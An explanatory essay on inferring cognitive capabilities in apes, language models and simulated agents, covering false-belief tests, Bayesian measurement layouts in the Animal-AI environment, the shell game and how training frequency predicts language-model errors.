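In the second test, the experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee between two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she could see a hand reaching for it, so a chimpanzee that wrongly assumed she couldn't see its hand would lose the food. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen lid, which the chimpanzee could see through while it was open. Once closed, it looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through it. A chimpanzee that remembered the screen and worked out what the experimenter could see should have stolen from the opaque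 box.

Eighteen chimpanzees had 24 trials each in this condition. They chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, significantly more than chance, and showed no such preference when the experimenter left the room. They did not improve over the trials, which is evidence against learning from reward, though a small amount of learning would be hard to detect with a preference this weak.

The effect amounts to one or two more correct choices in 24 than expected by chance. Forecasting a 0.56 chance of the opaque box on every trial gives an expected Brier score of 0.246, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. The result is evidence about whether some chimpanzees have the capability, but it is almost useless for predicting any one animal's next choice.

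The chimpanzees did no better when the second lid was visibly transparent, which suggests that their problem was not in remembering and projecting their own experience. They may have found the whole setup difficult. They had chosen correctly on at least 83 per cent of training trials before moving on, but in those trials they could use the direction the experimenter's body was facing.

### A barrier and a false belief

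Representing what someone believes goes beyond representing what they see, because a belief can be false. In the standard test, a character leaves an object in one place and goes away, someone moves it, and the character comes back. A child who understands false belief says that the character will look in the old place. Children usually pass between the ages of four and six. Great apes had repeatedly failed non-verbal tests of this kind, according to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked apes' eyes during films and found that the apes looked towards the place where a misinformed actor would be expected to search.

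The rule that agents tend to search for things where they last saw them could explain that result. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, therefore combined the film with the goggles test. They gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans about five minutes with a cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 of them and translucent from close up for the other 24, but both kinds looked identical from a distance.

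All the apes then saw the same film. A person in an ape costume, known as Kong, hides an object in one of two boxes while an actor watches. While the actor is behind the barrier, Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves. The actor comes back and reaches towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds. Apes that think the barrier is opaque should expect the actor to search the first box. Apes that think it is translucent should expect the actor to know that both boxes are empty, and so should favour neither.

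Because the film was the same, a rule that used only what happened on screen would predict the same looking in both groups. Kano and colleagues scored each ape by the time it spent looking at the first box minus the time on the second, divided by the total. But the score was significantly higher in the opaque group (*p* = 0.033), and only that group favoured the first box. The 11 apes in the opaque group that had not seen this version of the story in 2016 had an average score of 0.52, which means they spent about 76 per cent of their time looking at the boxes on the first one.

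The evidence is still fairly thin. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so had no score. The direction of the apes' first look did not differ between the groups (*p* = 0.46). Kano and colleagues predicted no particular effect in the translucent group, but bored apes would also have shown none. To check for boredom, the researchers measured how long the apes watched the barrier and the boxes during the film, and found no difference between the groups.

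The line-of-sight hypothesis also remains possible, as Kano and colleagues accept, if it is extended to say that agents search where they last had a clear line to the object and to specify whether this kind of barrier blocks that line. They also discuss a proposal by the psychologists Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill that apes may keep a simple record of where an agent last encountered an object, without representing beliefs. Such a record is enough to predict where someone will search, but it should fail when the mistake is about what an object is, for example when an actor sees the red side of a toy and then its blue side and takes them for two toys. Kano and colleagues call for a test of that kind.

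Results from other species are mixed. Ravens passed a version with peepholes (*Animal Social Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024), but *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result. Heyes (2015) recommends combining the goggles method with control films that replace agents with objects, and with tests on species that are unlikely to read minds. If those species also passed, the test would be measuring something simpler than mind-reading.

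### The transparent bag

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models had begun to pass false-belief tests written as short stories. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives the scores as 10 per cent for the oldest models, 35 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo and 90 per cent for GPT-4. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

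The same year, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories, and GPT-3.5 failed many of the altered versions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known change. In the original version, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should believe that it contains chocolate. In the altered version, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn.

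At least three mechanism hypotheses fit a model that passes the original. It may follow a *template*, recognising the type of story and answering with the label. It may engage in *belief tracking*, working out what the character knows from what the character perceives. Or it may track beliefs but miss the *transparency*, failing to infer that someone looking at a clear bag sees what is inside. A further change to the story would separate the explanations for a failure:

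| Story | Template | Belief tracking | Belief tracking, transparency missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Transparent bag | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Transparent bag, and the story says that the character notices the popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn |

GPT-3.5's answer of "chocolate" to the second story is evidence against full belief tracking, but it does not show which of the other two explanations is right. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that models trained only on text have never seen a transparent bag, which would favour the third column. This point applies less to many newer models, whose training includes images.

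GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 have since been superseded. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's principles, so that models could not rely on having memorised the published ones. They tested four models that reason step by step before answering, and Claude with its reasoning switched off. Each item was worth one point, with half a point for an answer that came close or that the model later corrected.

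| Model | Ten other items | Two items with transparent containers | Two items with an object *on* something instead of *in* it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In all four items that the models failed, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the owner could see it on returning. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The summary didn't mention that the flower was in plain view.

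de Haan and colleagues think that the models fail these items because they cannot picture the scene, and that reasoning makes models more reliable without giving them new social abilities. The gap between the two versions of Claude fits that view. Their account of the hard items is less convincing, since Claude's reasoning looks just as much like a template. Telling the models that Adu notices the flower on walking in would help to decide between the two.

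Part of the evidence for reliability is also ambiguous. Jake had put toys in a shoe box and labelled it himself, but Claude without reasoning said he would believe the label. When asked "Why?", it replied that the researchers were right to question this and changed its answer. It may already have had the ability, or it may have taken the question as a sign that it was wrong, much as Clever Hans took cues from his questioner.

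### Stories in which nobody is mistaken

A system that always answers with the old location will pass every test in which the character holds a false belief about where something is. Stories in which the character knows about the move are therefore needed as a control, much like the translucent barrier. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a benchmark called ParaphrasedToMi, which has both kinds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025:

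| Model | Correct, false belief | Correct, true belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

Both o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were almost perfect on the false-belief stories but did worse on the others. If most of their mistakes there were naming the old location, they gave that answer far too readily. On that assumption, o3-mini named the old location 28 percentage points more often when the character was mistaken than when the character was not, at both low and high effort. The identical gap would then mean that extra reasoning made o3-mini attribute false beliefs more often without improving its ability to tell when a character had one.

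### What happens inside the model

Researchers can intervene on the inner workings of a language model in ways they cannot with an ape. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, did this with two open models from 2024, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wrote matched stories about beliefs and about photographs. A photograph taken before an object moves shows the object in its old location, just as a character who missed the move still believes it is there, but the photograph involves no mind. They also used short Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old values when the original changes, while an aliased list changes too.

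They then studied the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. They took one head's output from the model's processing of one version of a story, inserted it into the processing of the other version, and measured how the answer shifted to determine what each head contributed. One group of heads, in the middle layers, detected whether a representation no longer matched the current state of the world. A later group retrieved the answer.

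Largely the same middle-layer heads performed this function for beliefs, photographs and code. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with that for code. When Sahin and colleagues adjusted these heads using a signal from the photograph stories, the answers about beliefs shifted slightly more than with the signal from the belief stories.

This is good evidence that, at least in these models, the behaviour doesn't come from a template specific to stories about people. It also gives no sign of a mechanism used only for representing minds, although Sahin and colleagues do not rule out such a mechanism or a very abstract template. Many researchers think people have such a mechanism, because one area of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. The simplest interpretation is that the models track outdated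 records, whether a mind or an object holds them. Apperly and Butterfill propose that apes similarly track an agent's last encounter with an object.

If that reading is right, the same heads should help on other social tasks that depend on comparing a representation with reality, but there is no reason to expect them to help a model work out what somebody wants. Even on belief stories, a model may fail before the comparison begins because it does not recognise what the character noticed. Sahin and colleagues did not test stories with several successive changes or nested beliefs. They do cite a 2026 study of Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know. The language models tested did worse than both humans and simple programs based on word similarity. Success on story tests had not carried over to the game, although Decrypto requires skill with word associations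 as well as insight into other players.

### The same standard for everyone

As Sahin and colleagues point out, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that adults also sometimes get altered items wrong. The eye-tracking tests are an even clearer case. Several teams have shown human infants and adults the version of the false-belief film that Kano's group used, and mostly could not reproduce the expected looking. Nobody concludes from this that human adults don't understand false belief, and a failure by the apes would have been equally poor evidence about them.

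As with the awkward trap tubes, a failure is weak evidence against a capability if subjects that have it often fail too. For an altered story, the share of people who pass is a reasonable first estimate of how often a subject that tracks beliefs would pass. Suppose that belief tracking and a template are equally probable before the test, and that a template fails an altered item 90 per cent of the time. A failure then reduces the probability of belief tracking to about 5 per cent if 95 per cent of people pass the item, but only to about 31 per cent if 60 per cent of people pass.

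The story about the flower may be of the second kind. A person asked where Adu will look might reasonably name the chest, because Adu expects the flower to be there until he sees otherwise. De Haan and colleagues gave the items only to models, so their results cannot show how many people would agree with the intended answer. The transparent bag is a fairer test, because the question is what the character believes while looking at the popcorn.

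Results also depend on how researchers chose the items. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on false-belief stories generated by a program. The program searched for stories that models would get wrong, so the figure is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o would fail on an ordinary story. A similar search would presumably find stories that confuse people too.

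Even failure on a fair test may show that a capability is narrow rather than absent. Claude with reasoning got ten altered items right and four wrong, and the four had a feature in common. It is more useful to say that this version of Claude tracks what characters have been told or have done, but tends to overlook what they would notice on returning to a scene, than to say simply that it can track beliefs, which predicts too few failures, or that it cannot, which predicts too many. Anyone could test the narrower description on new stories, provided they also gave the stories to people.

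The sceptical alternative applies to human successes too. In a commentary published with Heyes's 1998 article, the psychologist William Baum pointed out that children, like chimpanzees, can learn about others only from observable cues. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to test this. Researchers use a language model to measure how predictable each answer to a false-belief story is from the story's wording, then check whether what the character knows still helps to explain people's answers after accounting for that predictability. If it does not, people may also be relying on patterns in language.

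## Object permanence in simulated agents: inferring several capabilities at once

An agent that has watched a reward roll behind one of three walls needs several capabilities to find it. It needs object permanence to know that the reward still exists, memory to recall which wall it went behind, and navigation to get there in time. If the agent never arrives, it may lack any of the three. When dogs failed to find a hidden reward, researchers could test whether the container was distracting them by varying only the container. Testing one cause at a time becomes slow when there are many possible causes and several may be acting together.

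Comparing results across different tasks is quicker. Suppose an agent finds the reward only if it has object permanence, memory and the ability to navigate, and has a 50 per cent chance of having each, independently of the others. If it fails, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises from 50 to only 57 per cent. If it then passes a hard navigation task and a memory task, the only remaining explanation for the failure is that it lacks object permanence.

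Researchers can run tests like these in Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory for running animal-research experiments on computer programs, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023). The agent moves around a fenced arena 40 times as wide as itself and tries to collect green and yellow balls, which represent food, before time runs out. Red zones represent electric shocks. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and buttons, and can freeze the agent while a ball disappears from its view. The environment first appeared in 2019 with a contest, the Animal-AI Olympics, which tested entrants' agents on unseen tasks.

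Most animals want food and can walk to it, but experimenters can't assume that a program will seek a reward or be able to reach it. Tests for artificial agents therefore include many simple tasks with the reward in plain view.

### Measurement layouts

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) proposed a statistical model for this kind of inference, which they call a measurement layout. It works as follows:

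1. Describe each task instance by the features that might affect success, such as how far away the reward is, how small it is, and whether it starts behind the agent.
2. List the properties of the agent that might matter. These are its capabilities, its biases (such as a tendency to turn right) and a level of noise for behaviour that nothing else in the model explains.
3. Write linking functions, formulas that turn the features and properties into a probability of success.
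4. Work backwards from the agent's results to its profile.
5. Work forwards from the profile to predict results on new tasks.

The usual linking function is σ(capability − demand), where

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This gives 0.5 when the capability equals the demand, and approaches 1 as the capability rises further above it. A capability therefore has the same unit as its demand. If distance is in metres, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 has an even chance of reaching a reward 20 metres away, provided nothing else stops it.

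A contest entry called Juohmaru had an estimated navigation capability of 2.5 and a visual capability of 0.92. Take a reward at distance 1.5 with a visual demand of 0.5, where smaller rewards have higher demands. Leaving out bias and noise, the forecast is:

- navigation: σ(2.5 − 1.5) = 0.73
- vision: σ(0.92 − 0.5) = 0.60
- success: 0.73 × 0.60 = 0.44

If the reward moves to distance 4, the navigation figure drops to σ(−1.5) = 0.18 and the forecast to 0.11.

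Burden and colleagues multiply the two figures because neither capability can compensate for the other. An agent that can walk anywhere but can't see the reward will not find it. With a navigation figure of 0.95 and a vision figure of 0.05, the average would be 0.50, which is far too optimistic, while the product is about 0.05. A sum would make more sense for tasks that an agent could solve by either of two routes. Multiplying also assumes that success at one part doesn't make success at the other more likely once the model has accounted for the task's features.

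The full formula treats a reward behind the agent as 1.5 times as far away, which lowers the first forecast from 0.44 to 0.34. It also blends the result with a constant to allow for noise. For Juohmaru, the constant is 0.46 with a weight of 0.26, which barely changes the 0.44 forecast but raises the 0.11 forecast to 0.20.

Working backwards means finding the capability profiles that make the observed results likely. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be a good navigator with poor sight (navigation 4, vision 0.5) or a poor navigator with good sight (navigation 1, vision 1.5). It reaches a small reward nearby (distance 0.5, visual demand 1.5) but misses a large one far away (distance 4, visual demand 0). The probability of this pair of results is 0.18 for the good navigator and 0.30 for the poor one, so the agent has a 62 per cent chance of being the poor navigator. Five such pairs in total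 would raise this to 93 per cent.

The actual method considers every combination of values. For each agent, software uses only that agent's results to draw 2,000 sample profiles, favouring those that fit the results well. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain each estimate is.

### Sixty-eight contest entries

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 entries in the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple tasks in which the agent had to reach a reward. They knew nothing about how the agents worked.

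Entries with similar scores sometimes had different capability profiles. Thursday and MadStorks solved 30 and 28 per cent of the tasks and had similar visual capabilities. Thursday's estimated navigation capability was higher, at 0.71 against 0.39, but it also had a strong bias towards the right, which Burden and colleagues say is why it did no better. This explanation is plausible but poorly established. The two navigation estimates had standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.33, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Even Juohmaru, whose results followed the expected pattern closely, had an uncertain navigation estimate of 2.50 ± 1.08. Across that range, the forecast of 0.44 would vary from 0.29 to 0.54.

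To test the forecasts, Burden and colleagues held out a random fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest, and predicted the held-out results. They repeated this 15 times and compared the average Brier scores with those from always forecasting the agent's overall success rate. The layout gave better forecasts for agents that succeeded on between 20 and 70 per cent of tasks.

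The method was bound to do worse with the best agents. Under the published formulas, even an agent with the highest possible capabilities has a forecast probability of success of only 0.87 when the reward is the largest size and at zero distance. Several agents succeeded on 99 per cent of tasks, so forecasting 0.99 every time is more accurate for them. Estimating from the data how steeply success falls as tasks become more demanding would probably help.

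### Thirty agents with known profiles

Burden and colleagues could not check whether the estimated profiles were right, because nobody knew the contest entries' true capabilities. They therefore invented 30 agents and simulated their results. One team designed the agents. A second team, which did not know the designs, built the layout and tried to recover the profiles.

The tasks came from O-PIAAGETS, a battery that Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. In the cup tasks, a reward drops behind one of several walls, and the agent must choose a ramp from which it can't return. In the grid tasks, the reward drops into one of up to 12 holes. In the chick tasks, adapted from an experiment with day-old chicks, the reward rolls away and ends up behind a wall, sometimes while the lights are out. In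 control versions, the reward stays visible.

The layout for these tasks included seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. The demand on object permanence depended on the number of hiding places and how long the reward was hidden. The layout also multiplied the figure for object permanence by the figure for memory, because an agent that forgets where the reward went can't use the knowledge that it still exists.

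The second team described the agents correctly in about 75 per cent of cases, though this figure is partly subjective because Burden and colleagues judged for themselves whether a description matched. The method worked well for agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness. For example, one agent passed 95 per cent of tasks without lava and 10 per cent of those with it, and the team correctly concluded that it had object permanence but had trouble with lava.

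They also measured the typical (root-mean-square) error in each capability on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-hand column covers the 13 agents whose designs used only features that were in the layout:

| Capability | All 30 agents | 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
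| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

An error of 0.28 for object permanence, the capability the battery is designed to measure, is not impressive. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly, and 0.5 if they were all 0 or 1. The error for object permanence was less than half as large when the layout included the right features, though the error for vision was larger.

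A wrong profile can still give good forecasts. Agent 23, for example, could find hidden rewards in the cup tasks but not in the others. The layout didn't include the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent was weak in object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so "trouble with platforms" predicted its failures almost perfectly. The Brier score on held-out tasks was 0.012, against 0.250 for forecasting its average. But the forecast would probably be wrong on a cup task with a platform, which the battery did not contain.

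The layout predicted performance better than the average success rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. The held-out tasks came from the same battery as the others, so this is evidence that the layout can predict performance on new combinations of familiar features. Burden and colleagues expect the layout to lose less accuracy than the average if the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. They are probably right, but they did not test this.

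### The fraudsters

Two of the five agents for which the layout did worse than the average were what Burden and colleagues call fraudsters, agents with no object permanence that just went to where they had last seen the reward. The second team credited both with object permanence, describing one as a high performer with no particular weakness and the other as slightly biased to the left.

In the cup and grid tasks, the reward is where the agent last saw it, so the rule of going there works. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* how the chick tasks can expose an agent that relies on this rule. The lights go out while the rolling reward is midway between the two sides of the arena. When the lights come back on, the reward is out of sight. An agent with object permanence can work out which side the reward must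 be on, for example because only one wall is tall enough to hide it. A fraudster heads for the middle, where it last saw the reward, and falls into lava.

So the battery already contained a discriminating variant, but only 36 of the 2,188 instances were chick tasks that required object permanence, and the rule failed on just some of those. One fraudster passed about 99 per cent of the battery. The layout also could not represent "goes to where it last saw the reward", so it fitted the nearest profile it could, that of a capable agent with object permanence. Leaving *cueing* off the list of explanations for a correct sum leads to the same mistake.

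The error barely affects forecasts on the battery, where the fraudster's Brier score was 0.026. It would matter a great deal for a household robot, because people move things while the robot is elsewhere. If half of the robot's searches were for objects that had moved since it last saw them, forecasting 0.95 for every search would give a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

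Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would work only because somebody has already thought of the rule. A more direct remedy would be to add a feature recording whether the reward is still where the agent last saw it, and let the layout estimate how much this matters. The evaluator would still have to think of other shortcuts. For example, an agent that always looks behind the largest wall would pass many chick tasks but fail the cup tasks, where all the walls are equally wide. Using both kinds of task guards against both rules.

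### Agents that can't reach the reward

Voudouris and colleagues also gave the battery to real agents. They trained agents with two learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3, and compared them with 30 children aged four to seven, agents that moved at random, and a program that followed fixed rules. The rule-following program approached any reward it could see, avoided red zones and went around walls, but had no memory. "Dreamer 3" is the version of Dreamer-v3 that they trained on all the basic and control tasks:

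| Tasks passed | Children | Rule-following program | Dreamer 3 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups, reward visible | 47% | 42% | 1% | 13% |
| Cups, reward hidden | 61% | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| Grid, reward visible | 71% | 58% | 70% | 9% |
| Grid, reward hidden | 69% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| Chick, reward visible | 71% | 68% | 41% | 7% |
| Chick, reward hidden | 68% | 49% | 21% | 3% |

Dreamer 3's failures in the cup tasks don't show whether it had object permanence, because it failed almost as often when it could see the reward. In the grid tasks, however, it reached a visible reward in a hole 70 per cent of the time but a hidden one only 6 per cent of the time, so it probably lacked object permanence, memory or both.

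The rule-following program has no memory, yet it found the reward in 49 per cent of the hidden chick tasks, probably because going around walls sometimes brings the reward into view. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of object permanence by itself. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence. The children played 51 of the 4,202 tasks, and only one visible cup task, so the comparison between columns is approximate.

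*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in the same environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received pictures of the arena and replied with commands such as "go forward 10" or "turn 90 degrees". On 40 tasks from ten levels of difficulty, the models had some success at the two easiest levels and little at the harder ones. Children aged six to ten did better at every level.

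The results provide little evidence about object permanence even in these models, which have long since been superseded. The models got a new picture only after each batch of commands, so a model that turned around in one batch could miss a reward beside it. They often narrowly missed rewards they were heading for, and they could send at most 30 batches per task. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning the tasks were meant to test.

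Such failures reveal little about object permanence, as the multiplication in a measurement layout shows. If a model can get to only one reward in 20, it will pass at most 5 per cent of tasks, however good its object permanence. Each level had 12 trials. If the trials are independent, this model would fail all 12 with probability 0.54 even with perfect object permanence, so 12 failures lower the probability that it has the capability only from 50 to 35 per cent.

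### Language models on rodent tasks

Newer models do much better when steering is easy. For *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) rebuilt nine classic rat and mouse experiments as grids of text characters and gave them to 13 language models. The instructions covered how to move but not what the goal was, so the models had to discover it from rewards, as a rodent would. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7 per cent of trials, the best openly available model on 68.0 per cent, and random moves on 38.0 per cent. Bugaud's rough estimate for trained rodents is 78.9 per cent.

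It isn't clear that Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed the rodents. Each model attempted every experiment in three visual formats, and Bugaud counted only its best format. With ten trials per format, a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in all three would average about 90 per cent by this measure. Using the main format alone lowers the models' scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 at about 72 to 82 per cent. The water maze, a test of spatial learning, also has a confound. Its escape platform is supposed to be hidden, but the text grid shows it as a symbol.

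The results for individual tasks are more useful. In the radial arm maze, an animal must collect food from four of eight arms without going back to any, which requires working memory. No openly available model succeeded on more than 10 per cent of trials, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved every one. In another task, a signal warns of a coming shock, and the subject must move to the other compartment in time. A small open model with 32 billion parameters succeeded on 95 per cent of trials, while most of the leading models succeeded on 10 to 40 per cent. Bugaud suggests that the leading models are more cautious about acting early. If so, the gap reflects a difference in propensity and should narrow if the models have more time to learn.

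The set-up also affected scores. Changing how many past moves a model could see, how many moves it made at a time or how the prompt was worded raised one model's success rate from 20 to 57 per cent. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as measurements of a model together with its interface.

### Cooperation and office work

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used measurement layouts to study groups of agents in *Beyond the high score*. They analysed the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams entered groups of agents that had to deal with unfamiliar agents in simulated social situations. They labelled each situation with the kinds of cooperation it demanded and inferred a profile of cooperative abilities for each entry. The profiles predicted performance in the contest, but some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones. The best-scoring entries were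 especially likely to do well in situations that needed no cooperation. According to the organisers, the winning team had hard-coded its strategy for particular environments.

The layout could reveal this pattern because it included the demand for cooperation, whereas the layout for hidden rewards had no feature that separated fraudsters from honest agents. Tešić and colleagues also compared layouts with assessors, which predict success directly from a task's features. An assessor may learn that a system succeeds on easy and hard tasks but fails on those in between, a pattern that may fit the data but makes little sense as a capability.

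*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* applies a similar method to six AI systems, after checking that the method can recover the known profiles of synthetic agents. To match the systems to jobs, the paper asks 410 employees which capabilities matter most in their work and gives those capabilities more weight, but it does not check whether a system reaches the level a job requires. A system could therefore get a good rating for a job despite lacking a capability essential to it. Multiplying the capability scores together would prevent this. The paper presents its ratings as a way to choose what to try out and says that they do not replace a trial.

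### The shell game

The newest results on hidden objects come from the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups around. After enough swaps, going to where the ball was last visible is no better than guessing.

Small changes to a task can change which capability it measures. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) points out that some earlier videos used transparent cups or cups that looked different from one another, so a model could find the ball without tracking it. With only two cups, a model can find the ball from whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Videos without any swaps mainly test object permanence, while longer games increasingly test whether the model can keep updating its memory, so a model that loses the ball after 16 swaps may still have object permanence.

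Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested models from 2026 on games of different lengths. Guessing would be right a third of the time:

| Model | 5 swaps of cups | 16 swaps of cups | 50 swaps of shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% | 40% |
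| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| The same model with recurrence | 100% | 91% | 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Sol on short games but far worse on long ones. A forecast from the short games would have missed this if it assumed that each swap carries the same risk of losing the ball, after which the model guesses. Under that assumption, Claude's 96 per cent at five swaps implies 88 per cent at 16, and GPT-6 Sol's 84 per cent implies 61 per cent. With only 50 short videos, chance could explain why GPT-6 Sol beat its forecast, but not why Claude fell to 34 per cent. Something else must have changed in the longer games, such as how reliably the model could follow a longer video, but the scores alone don't show what it was.

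Ye and colleagues attribute the failures of models that answer directly to their fixed number of layers. The model must apply each swap to the result of the one before, but its layers allow only a limited number of updates before it answers. To test this, they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on videos of the game, with and without a recurrent connection that lets each layer reuse its own earlier output. Only the recurrent version coped with games longer than those in training, as this explanation predicts.

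Measurements inside the models support the same explanation. Without recurrence, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer later for every two swaps, and the model ran out of layers after about ten swaps. With recurrence, the position was readable after the same layer however many swaps there were. Ye and colleagues had trained the recurrent model on shell games of at most 30 swaps, and it was still right 84 per cent of the time after 100.

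## Predicting a language model's errors from how it was trained

In the shell game, the model lost the ball because it had a fixed number of layers. Researchers can also use a language model's training to predict where it should struggle, because they know a good deal about what it learned from and what its training rewarded.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compare this to a method from biology. Some birds bury seeds and dig them up months later, so a biologist would expect them to have good spatial memory. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do remember locations better than scrub jays, relatives that depend less on stored food. The main task in a language model's training is predicting the next word of text from the internet. From this, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

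1. A model will do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
2. It will do worse on a rare task than on a common one that is no more complex.
3. It will sometimes do worse when the question is an improbable piece of text, but this will matter less.

All three are comparisons. None of them says that a model cannot do a task.

### Why an improbable answer should be harder

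A system that predicts text looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second is how common the answer is in text generally. If a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, so it leaves some probability on near misses, and a near miss that is much more common than the correct answer can win.

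Suppose a model is decoding a sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl". From the coded letters alone, it puts the odds at 9 to 1 for "owl" over "own", but "own" is 200 times as common in that position. The overall odds on "owl", the correct word, are then 9 to 200, a probability of about 4 per cent. If the model read the code more reliably and the letters alone gave odds of 1,000 to 1, the overall odds would be 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. How common a word is should therefore matter less as a model masters a task. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out.

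The second prediction follows because a model sees fewer examples of a rare task and so gets less practice at it. Lack of practice also matters for improbable questions, but only when answering requires having seen that particular input before. Improbable answers should be harder to get right whenever the model is unsure.

### Ciphers, sorting and wrong words

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The most common shifts in internet text are 13 (used to hide spoilers), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1. A model that had learned the general procedure should be able to decode any shift, and if it did worse on some, they would presumably be the larger ones.

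GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It decoded at least 50 per cent with a shift of 13 and less than 3 per cent with all other shifts. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using the general procedure. It did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which doesn't fit the prediction, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the text that the researchers counted. GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

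The results for other tasks followed the same pattern:

| GPT-4's task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probable sentence: 51% | Improbable word sequence: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable sentence: 97% | Improbable word sequence: 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | Probable sentence: 83% | Improbable word sequence: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
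| Sort words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |

(The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.)

Sorting in reverse might be harder regardless of how often text mentions it, so McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on sorting numbers. Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in text as reverse alphabetical order, whereas ascending and descending numerical order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

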